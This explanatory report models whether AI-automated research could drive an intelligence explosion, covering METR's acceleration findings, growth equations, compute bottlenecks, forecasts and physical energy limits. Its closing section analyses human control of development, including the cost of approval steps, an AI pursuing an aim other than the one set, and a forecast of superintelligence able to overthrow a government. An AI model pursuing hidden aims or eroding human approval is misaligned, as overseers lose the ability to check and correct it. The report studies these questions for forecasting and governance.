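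The best evidence on speed comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

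The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and says that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. The result still surprised some specialists. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

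Adding AI researchers to human ones speeds up progress once, even if each later improvement is harder to find, so a doubling in the pace of research does not show that progress will keep accelerating. The acceleration continues by itself only if each round of research produces enough extra efficiency to more than offset the added difficulty of the next.

There is less public evidence on chip design. Google has used machine learning since 2020 to arrange blocks of circuitry on its AI chips, although other researchers dispute how much better the layouts are than those of existing tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had removed unnecessary bits from a multiplication circuit for a future Google chip. AlphaEvolve also made one part of the software for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Google could use the faster software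 immediately, but had to manufacture and install the new chips before the circuit could save energy.

### A growth equation

A simple model shows when the software loop would keep accelerating. Let C be the total research done so far and S the efficiency of AI software, both equal to 1 at the start. The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles, so

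S = C^r

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research. Research then accumulates at a rate equal to S:

dC/dt = C^r

One unit of time is how long it would take to double total research at the starting pace. Dividing both sides by C^r and integrating from C = 1 gives

(C^(1−r) − 1) / (1 − r) = t, when r is not 1

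The solution depends on whether r is below, equal to or above 1:

- When r is below 1, C = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1−r)). Growth continues forever but is slower than exponential. With r = 0.5, efficiency is S = 1 + t/2, a straight line.
- When r = 1, C and S both equal e^t, which is exponential growth.
- When r is above 1, the same formula reaches infinity at t = 1/(r − 1). With r = 1.5, C = 1/(1 − t/2)² and S = 1/(1 − t/2)³, so both become infinite at t = 2.

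| Efficiency S at time t | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.95 | 2 |
| r = 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| r = 1.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 8 | 64 | 8,000 | infinite |

Each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.586 units of time, the second 0.414 and the third 0.293, and the infinite series adds up to 2 units. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last.

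### What happens when efficiency has a ceiling

The equation gives infinity because S = C^1.5 lets efficiency rise forever. A ceiling M changes that relationship to

S = C^1.5 / (1 + C^1.5/M)

When C is small, this is almost the same as C^1.5. When C is large, S approaches M. The solution is now

t = 2(1 − 1/√C) + (C − 1)/M

The first term is the old solution and never exceeds 2. The second term increases with C, so C is finite at every date, including t = 2. The table compares the two curves for a ceiling of 1,000.

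| Time | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S with no ceiling | 8 | 64 | 8,000 | infinite | – | – | – |
| S with a ceiling of 1,000 | 7.9 | 56 | 502 | 668 | 934 | 972 | 989 |

The bounded curve stays close to the unbounded one at first, then flattens. It remains finite at t = 2, where the unbounded curve becomes infinite. That infinity came from assuming that efficiency could always rise further, which is impossible for a fixed task on fixed hardware.

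Raising the ceiling greatly increases how far efficiency rises but barely changes when it rises. Efficiency is halfway to a ceiling of 1,000 at t = 1.90 and halfway to a ceiling of a million at t = 1.99. In defence of such models, Ord makes the related point that even if a hyperbola describes only a short period, efficiency could grow by many orders of magnitude during it.

The equation also assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the next, so its doublings soon become impossibly short. If one unit of time is three years and r = 1.5, the tenth doubling of total research takes four weeks and the twentieth takes 21 hours, which is less time than it takes to train a new large model. Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite by a finite date unless the time each round of improvement takes approaches zero, however large the improvement in each round. Acceleration would therefore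 probably end when AI developers could no longer shorten the rounds, which might happen long before software reached its ceiling.

In theory, growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite by any date. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, where A measures AI capability and log is the natural logarithm. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 10^2.7 after one unit of time, 10^7.4 after two and 10^20 after three. Whether modelled growth becomes infinite by a finite date therefore depends on the choice of formula as well as on the strength of the feedback.

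### Estimates of r

No one can observe r directly. When research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and both rates are hard to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of each. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. One study found that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and makes up a third of research effort, and chips make up the rest, research effort grows about threefold a year. The table shows the value of r implied by each estimate of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

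| Estimated gain in software efficiency a year | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, initial training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold, initial training of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold, initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold, all software | 1.1 |
| 10-fold, all software | 2.1 |

These values are rough because AI companies do not publish how much computing their AI researchers use. The published estimates of software progress vary enough on their own to put r above or below 1.

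In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a single r is too simple because it treats all research as interchangeable. That would imply that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

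Computing efficiency and AI capability both have to improve fast enough for acceleration to continue. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace. More capable AI can take over some of those tasks, but without efficiency gains the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to research for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. These returns are the closest equivalent to r in the growth equation. At r = 1.07, the equation would reach infinity after 14 units of time, compared with 2 at r = 1.5. At the low end of the interval, it would never reach infinity.

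For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's data on the task length, measured in human working time, at which AI succeeds half the time. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Converting it into a share of research tasks requires an assumption about how task lengths are distributed. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks longer than a given length falls by the same factor each time that length doubles. This gives an estimate of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

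When Tadepalli drew every input at random from its range, progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. The outcome depended most on how fast software efficiency has been improving. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations that used the slowest fifth of values for this rate, and in 85% of those that used the fastest fifth. Better measurements of software progress would therefore help more in predicting whether acceleration would last than better measurements of what AI can do.

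Cunningham and colleagues take a more direct approach, asking how much more productive AI research becomes when AI models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since AI coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration but has been getting stronger. However, people's reports of their own productivity are weak evidence, and METR's finding of a doubled pace came out two months later.

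Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, training involves two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half of the computing, making one infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of training. They expect AI to help most with work whose results take little computing to check, such as making an existing model run faster. Testing a new design for a large model takes much more.

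### The compute bottleneck

The growth equation assumes that research grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, extra researchers may have to wait for results.

Economists often describe such a bottleneck with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

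Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is the computing available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, whether human or AI. All three are 1 today, and the two inputs, K and L, have equal weight. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits Y, however much there is of the other.

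With K fixed at 1 and ρ = −0.2, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y approaches (½)^(1/−0.2) = (½)^(−5) = 32. Unlimited AI researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast as today. The table gives the speed for other values.

| Research labour | Speed at ρ = −0.4 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
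| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited |

The three columns hardly differ at first, so early acceleration would reveal little about the eventual limit.

A limit on research speed prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, even if efficiency has no ceiling. In the growth equation with r = 1.5, research reaches 32 times its starting speed at t = 1.37. If it continued at that constant speed, S would be about 166 at t = 2 instead of infinite. S would keep rising afterwards, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

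Epoch AI used ρ = −0.4, based on a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Forethought reports that economy-wide estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit progress to between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Forethought gives several reasons why ρ might be closer to zero in AI research.

The economic studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure what happens when firms hire more workers, not when workers become smarter or think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. These points make the manufacturing figure unreliable, but they don't show what the correct figure is.

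Bottlenecks also tend to weaken as firms reorganise around whatever they have in abundance. Over long periods, ρ = 0 fits economic growth well. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. That assumes they can find a way of working that needs fewer experiments, which the sceptics doubt.

Forethought points out that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. K would then grow with L, and the limit of 32 would no longer apply. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that their number doesn't grow. Forethought replies that software progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments companies can run has fallen because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. But total computing for research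 grew enormously over the same period, so the decade does not show what would happen if that growth stopped.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing and labour can replace each other at AI companies. In their main model, the two are readily interchangeable. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, they can hardly replace each other at all. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether large experiments are essential.

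Forethought also considers low speed limits implausible in themselves. It doubts that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress by less than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. This judgement is based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could defend a lower limit. Its best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited computing power would barely slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion but could stop it after a few orders of magnitude.

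Tadepalli's 49% does not account for this problem, because the model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing their experiments need. Including experiments could only make sustained acceleration less likely.

### What forecasters expect

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by 13 November expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

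Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. AI models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel expects AI models to be even better suited to AI research, because AI companies care whether a method works and need new theory less than mathematicians do. Many advances in AI also come from combining known ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

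The comparison with mathematics works best for research that takes little compute to test. A computer can check a formal proof without training anything, but finding out whether a new method improves a large model may take thousands of chips. The compute bottleneck could therefore slow AI research even though it hasn't slowed mathematics.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a discussion published on 27 November, Erdil said the evidence does not justify much confidence that better software alone could sustain an explosion on a fixed supply of chips. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

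| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought (2025) | Effective compute for training grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware | 10–40% |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | about 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | over 50% |
| Paul Christiano, AI researcher | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |

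Christiano's figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The forecasts concern different events, and only Erdil's and Kokotajlo's are directly comparable. Those two differ by at least 30 percentage points, though both men said the gap mattered less than the need for a plan.

Some shorter forecasts extrapolate Anthropic's figures. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Claude's share of the research cannot exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow at some point, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest. Even full automation would not guarantee an explosion, because if r were below 1, each doubling of efficiency would still take longer than the one before.

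## From efficiency ceilings to forecasts of AI capability

Whether or not AI research comes to accelerate itself, forecasters predict capability from efficiency in two steps. They project how much effective compute AI developers will have, then use past models' results to estimate how well a model trained with that much compute would perform.

### Spending, chips and software

The projection multiplies three factors:

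effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × software efficiency

Spending multiplied by operations per dollar gives the number of operations in a training run. Multiplying that number by software efficiency, which is 1 at the reference date and rises as programs improve, gives effective compute. A company that doubles its spending, buys chips that do 1.5 times as many operations per dollar and makes its software three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute.

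In figures updated in November 2026, Epoch AI reports that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold growth it reports for training compute. For software, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study, and the table assumes threefold.

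| Factor | Growth a year | Orders of magnitude a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5-fold | 0.54 | 46% |
| Operations per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.17 | 14% |
| Software efficiency | 3-fold | 0.48 | 40% |
| Effective compute | 16-fold | 1.19 | 100% |

Better and cheaper chips contribute only 12% to 17% of the growth in effective compute, depending on where software falls in the two- to sixfold range. If chips stopped improving, effective compute would still grow about tenfold a year.

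Over a longer period they matter more, because spending cannot keep growing at this rate. Training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 cost about $500 million, and at 3.5-fold growth a year the largest training run would cost $11 trillion eight years later. The supply of chips could run short sooner. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a leading training run occupies about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips, whose total computing power grows 2.3-fold a year. If leading runs grew fivefold a year, a single run would need all the installed chips in about five years. After that, growth in training would depend on more chips, better chips and better software.

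The three factors also affect one another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years software improved training efficiency more than 10,000-fold, while the computing used grew 10-million-fold. But when its researchers tested individual innovations, most gave small gains that did not depend on scale, and together the gains came to less than tenfold. They suggest that much of the remaining progress came from methods that work better in larger training runs. If so, some of the growth credited to software would fade once spending levelled off.

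### What a factor of ten buys

Performance tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so each factor of ten adds a similar amount. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. With effective compute growing by 1.19 orders of magnitude a year, that makes about 12 points for each factor of ten:

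score = starting score + 12 × log₁₀(growth in effective compute)

A hundredfold increase in effective compute would add 24 points to the score, and a thousandfold increase would add 36. Exponential growth in effective compute therefore raises the score only linearly.

The slope of 12 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute is not fixed. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, or about 5 for each tenfold increase if effective compute grew equally fast. A forecaster who had extended that trend would have missed more than half of the later rise. A forecaster could instead hold the slope fixed and treat the change as a jump in software efficiency, but would then have to predict such jumps.

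Companies also differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that GPT-5 came out only a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute. If software efficiency triples each year, a month of progress would save only about 10%. A model's performance also varies by subject, which a single score does not show. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable scores 167.

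A fixed step in performance can still make a large practical difference. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong and a single mistake ruins a task. It will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. If ten times the effective compute halves the error rate, it will complete 61% of such tasks, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time will double from 69 steps to 138. Each further tenfold increase in effective compute would double that length again.

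*AI in 2030* notes that such extrapolation works only for tasks on which AI has already begun to improve, and says that it cannot predict when AI will match skilled people at every mental task. Its example of a task on which AI had improved little with scale was proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help. In November 2026 Patel reported that an AI model had since solved a Millennium Prize problem.

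### Forethought's estimate of the room left

In March 2025, Forethought estimated how far effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits. It called the work a rough research note and left out human constraints.

| Source of growth | Reasoning | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 to match human learning, then 4–10 to surpass it | about 12 |
| Chip technology | 2 with silicon, more if chips approach the Landauer limit | 2 to 6 |
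| Chip production on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy | about 5 |
| Chip production in space | A billion times more solar energy | about 9 |

Forethought estimates that better software alone would give 12 orders of magnitude. Adding the best chips brings the total to 18, adding production on Earth brings it to 23, and adding solar power from space brings it to 32. Forethought rounded the chip estimate down from about 6.5 and the production estimate down from about 5.5, so the last two totals should be about 24 and 33.

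The line for production starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which Forethought put at 0.1% to 0.3% and thought could rise to between 10% and 30%. The 3,000-fold increase in energy is harder to accept, because it would raise humanity's energy use from Sharma's figure of 2 × 10¹³ watts to 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Using Sharma's figure of 10¹⁶ watts for a civilisation with a planet's worth of energy would lower this line to 4.7 orders of magnitude.

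### Testing the software estimate

The largest line is also the least certain. Forethought estimated that a person's brain performs 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If GPT-6 were about as capable as a person, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than human learning. Since people already learn that efficiently, it is physically possible, and software could improve by at least that factor.

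The 10²⁹ figure assumed that training compute would grow as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4, about 100-fold for each generation. This was a bold extrapolation, because the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, xAI's Grok-3, had come out only the month before. The pattern broke with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that new methods for training reasoning let developers cut initial training compute about tenfold for the same performance. OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because it lacked the time and data to use them at full scale.

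OpenAI has not published how many operations it took to train GPT-6 Astra, but a rough estimate is possible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* gives the number of chips. According to *How to update if pre-training is dead*, the chips in OpenAI's large Texas site each do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits. If 100,000 of them ran at half speed for 100 days, they would do about 10²⁷ operations. Using NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips at 8 bits would raise this to about 8 × 10²⁷. Both estimates are well below 10²⁹. The lower one matches what Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-5 would have needed on the old trend.

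The figure for human learning is also uncertain. It corresponds to 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years, but Sharma reports estimates of the brain's speed from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and uses 10¹⁶. The table shows how both changes affect the result.

| | Forethought | GPT-6 at 10²⁷ | Also a brain at 10¹⁶ a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations to train GPT-6 | 10²⁹ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Operations in human learning | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
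| Gap, in orders of magnitude | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Total with 4–10 more | 9–15 | 7–13 | 6–12 |
| Midpoint | 12 | 10 | 9 |

The comparison still treats GPT-6 as equal to one person, which is hard to judge because the model knows far more than anyone but fails at some things people find easy. It also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began. This omission is only a limited problem, because the resources needed to design a learning method are separate from those needed to use it. However, developers may have to do a great deal of research to find a method as good as the brain's.

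The estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning rests on judgement. Forethought reasons that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that training material could be much better than ordinary experience, and that evolution had to fit the brain into a body. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but nobody has measured how much. If large software gains depend on ever larger training runs, a company with a fixed number of chips could not achieve all of them.

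Even the lower midpoint of nine orders of magnitude is a billionfold gain, which would take 19 years at threefold a year. In the earlier example, in which each factor of ten halves the error rate, this gain would take the model from 69-step tasks to tasks of about 35,000 steps. At a minute a step, that is an increase from about an hour's work to about fifteen working weeks. More efficient chips and programs can also run proportionally more copies of the same model. A 200-fold improvement in chips would let the same electricity run 200 times as many copies.

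### The energy bound on silicon

Epoch AI has also estimated the largest training run that silicon chips could carry out in a year. It multiplied the typical ceiling from its model of silicon by the world's energy use in 2021:

2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule × 5 × 10²⁰ joules a year = 1.5 × 10³⁵ operations a year

Epoch AI rounds this to 10³⁵, about 10 billion times the computing used to train GPT-4.

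The calculation assumes that a single training run uses all of humanity's energy for a year, including the fuel now burned in cars and furnaces. It also assumes that every joule reaches the arithmetic circuits, with none lost in power stations or used for memory or cooling. Electricity supplies only about a fifth of that energy, so counting only electricity would lower the bound to about 3 × 10³⁴ operations. A run that used 1% of the world's electricity could do 3 × 10³² operations. The bound is for 16-bit numbers, though, and would be 16 times higher with 4-bit numbers.

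If GPT-6 Astra took 10²⁷ operations and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a training run would reach the bound in about 12 years. The trend would almost certainly become unaffordable first, because 5 × 10²⁰ joules of electricity would cost $14 trillion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI expects larger runs to require a radical change such as adiabatic computing. The bound limits only physical operations, so better software could raise effective compute beyond it.

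### Would energy or heat run out first?

Sharma calculates that at 10¹² operations per joule, all the energy people now use could support 2 × 10²⁵ operations a second. In 2024 the world's AI hardware performed between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² operations a second, at most about 1/1,800 of that. Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year, 0.24% of humanity's energy use, and the International Energy Agency expects them to use about 945 TWh by 2030. Sharma concludes that physical capacity is not the constraint. That is true of the world's total supply, but a company needs power at a particular site, and Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

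Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, also conclude that the constraint in 2024 was the number of chips in use. They estimate that the electricity for AI in the United States could have produced 44,500 tokens a day for every person on Earth, whereas the world used about 125 per person. This comparison does not support their conclusion, because the 65 TWh behind the larger number was not spare; it is what AI is thought to have consumed that year. At their estimate of the energy used per token, the tokens people used would account for only 0.2 TWh. Training explains part of the difference, but the token count or the energy per token must also be far too low.

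Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, argue that heat will soon be the limit. By their calculation, the Earth can absorb another 1.42 × 10²³ joules before it warms by 1.5 °C. It currently gains 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, which leaves 6.5 years. They warn that runaway growth in AI could shorten this to four or five years.

Almost none of that heat comes from computers. Data centres released about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ joules in 2024, roughly 1/15,000 of the heat the Earth gained. Zhu and Zhu call AI a minor factor today and carbon emissions the main cause. To shorten the countdown to five years, AI would have to add 6.5 × 10²¹ joules a year, ten times humanity's current total energy use.

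Heat would matter at the scale Forethought considers for the distant future. Spread over the Earth's surface, 6 × 10¹⁶ watts is nearly 120 watts per square metre, while the Earth's present energy imbalance is 1.36. Solar panels on the ground would mostly use sunlight that warms the planet anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than pale ground does. The same power from nuclear reactors would make the Earth uninhabitable. Chips in orbit could radiate their heat into space, but Zhu and Zhu doubt this could work on a large scale, because objects in a vacuum shed heat slowly and launches use a lot of energy.

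### Cheaper computing and total energy use

More efficient computing doesn't necessarily save energy. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that efficient steam engines had increased England's use of coal, because they made it worth burning in industries that had never used it. Litowitz and colleagues expect the same to happen with AI. They argue that each tenfold fall in the cost of tokens enlarges the market more than tenfold, and point to the surge in demand after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025.

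Whether total energy use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a 1% fall in price raises demand by about ε%, and a software improvement halves both the price and the energy use of a token. Demand then grows by a factor of 2^ε, and total energy use changes by a factor of 2^(ε−1). With ε = 1.5, people use 2.8 times as many tokens and 41% more energy. With ε = 0.5, energy use falls by 29%. Total energy use therefore rises, as in Jevons's effect, only if ε is above 1. Litowitz and colleagues assert that this is true for AI but do not measure it, and the growth in demand since DeepSeek's release also reflects better models.

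A chip that only saves energy would raise demand much less. Electricity is only about 9% of an H100's five-year cost, so halving its energy use would cut the total by only 4.5%. Even with ε = 1.5, demand would rise by about 7% and total energy use would fall by 46%. Rebound is more likely when software or cheaper manufacturing lowers the whole cost of an answer. *AI in 2030* forecasts that AI's energy use will grow about 1.6-fold a year, despite steady gains in efficiency.

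### The pace of human and organisational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of that change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

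Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If discovery took four years and trials took eight, making discovery instant would cut the total only from twelve years to eight, however much effective compute was used. *AI in 2030* similarly predicts that any drug approved by 2030 was already in development in 2025. It forecasts faster progress in software and mathematics, where researchers need fewer experiments.

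Kapoor and colleagues also argue that AI's performance on open-ended tasks is falling further behind its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If that gap persists, forecasts fitted to benchmarks will overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, because most benchmarks use tasks with checkable answers. This argument and the previous one could fail independently. For example, better models might close the gap in open-ended research even if trials still take eight years.

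They also think the delays could be shortened. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some drug tests and how regulators could work differently. Such changes would let patients benefit sooner without further gains in computing efficiency.

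## What human control over development would change

Slow trials and slow organisations delay the effects of AI whether or not anyone intends it. People can also slow or steer AI development on purpose. The effect on computing efficiency depends on the kind of control they use.

### Four forms of control

People can do the research themselves and use AI only as a tool. This has the largest effect on speed, because better software no longer adds researchers. Suppose, in the growth model for self-improving AI, that the returns to research are 1.5, the ceiling is 1,000 times today's efficiency, and total research would double in three years at the starting pace. Total research would have to grow 100-fold to bring efficiency halfway to the ceiling. AI that did all the research on a fixed number of chips would get there in 5.7 years. A human workforce would take about 300 years if its size stayed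 constant, or about 55 if it grew by 5% a year.

AI can instead do the research while people approve each step. Development is then delayed by the time approval takes, and it stops if the approvers refuse to continue.

Governments and companies can also set rules in advance. Limiting inputs, such as the number of chips, mostly affects the speed of development, while limiting results, such as how capable a model may be, stops development at a set level for as long as developers obey the rule.

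People can instead set only the aims and leave the rest to AI. This hardly affects the speed of development, but it determines which efficiency limit matters. A company that asks for the cheapest readable translation will get a different program from one that asks for the most accurate, and each kind of translation has its own minimum number of operations. An aim can include a stopping point, but that offers no protection if the AI pursues a different aim.

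| Form of control | Ceiling | Speed of approach | Where development stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research | Unchanged | Much slower | Where people run out of money or interest |
| People approve each step | Lower if they reject designs they cannot check | Limited by the time approval takes | Where they refuse |
| Rules or agreements | Lower if they ban a technology | Slower if they limit chips or research | At the limit, if developers obey it |
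| People set the aims | Unchanged for each task, but the aim selects the task | Hardly affected | Where the aim says, if the AI follows it |

### Why physical ceilings are the same for everyone

The argument that a ceiling does not depend on who controls development has four premises:

1. A ceiling on efficiency is a minimum cost under stated conditions, such as the least heat for erasing a bit at room temperature or the fewest comparisons for sorting a list.
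2. What a chip or program costs to run depends on its structure, whoever designed it.
3. Any design that AI could find is also one that people could build, and the reverse.
4. The best design in a set is the same however anyone searches the set.

If all four premises are true, people and AI systems face the same limit. The third premise concerns what is possible, not how long it takes. People might need centuries to think of a design that AI finds in a week, but they could still build it from the description.

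One objection is that human control may rule out designs that no human can check. The conclusion covers all possible designs, but approvers may accept only some of them, and the best of those can't be better than the best overall. Suppose the best translation program that people can check needs ten times as many operations as the best one overall. If people insist on checking every program, the number of pages translated per joule can reach only a tenth of its ceiling, although the number of operations per joule can still reach its own ceiling.

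Software is more exposed to this loss than hardware. Most of a chip is copies of a few simple circuits, which engineers can test one at a time, while a trained AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote or can fully interpret. The loss also depends on what counts as checking. An AI system could supply a proof that its program is correct, and people would then only have to trust the small program that verifies proofs. This works when people can state exactly what they want, as with sorting, but nobody can yet state exactly what makes medical advice good.

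People may also choose to stop short of the ceiling by leaving a technology undeveloped, which would make the ceiling a poor guide to where efficiency ends up. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional silicon has room for a roughly 200-fold gain, and a society that never built reversible chips would stay below that limit by choice. A limit on capability is different, because developers who stopped making models more capable could still make the same models cheaper to run.

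### What approval costs

Let h be the share of each development cycle that human approval takes today, and suppose AI makes everything else s times as fast. A cycle that used to take one unit of time now takes h + (1 − h)/s, so development speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/h. This is Amdahl's law, with approval as the part that does not speed up. If approval takes 10% of each cycle, development can never become more than ten times as fast.

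| Approval's share of a cycle today | Other work 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If human approval takes 10% of a development cycle and the rest becomes 100 times as fast, approval will take 92% of the new, shorter cycle. The faster AI works, the more a company gains by reducing the time spent on human approval. Cutting approval from 10% to 1% of the original cycle would raise the maximum overall speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold.

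To save some time without weakening approval, a company can review several designs at once or continue other work while it waits. It can also have AI prepare the evidence, but then the approvers depend on the kind of system they are supposed to check.

Any fixed delay in each round of improvement rules out infinite growth by a finite date, because no round can be shorter than the delay. Efficiency can still rise very fast.

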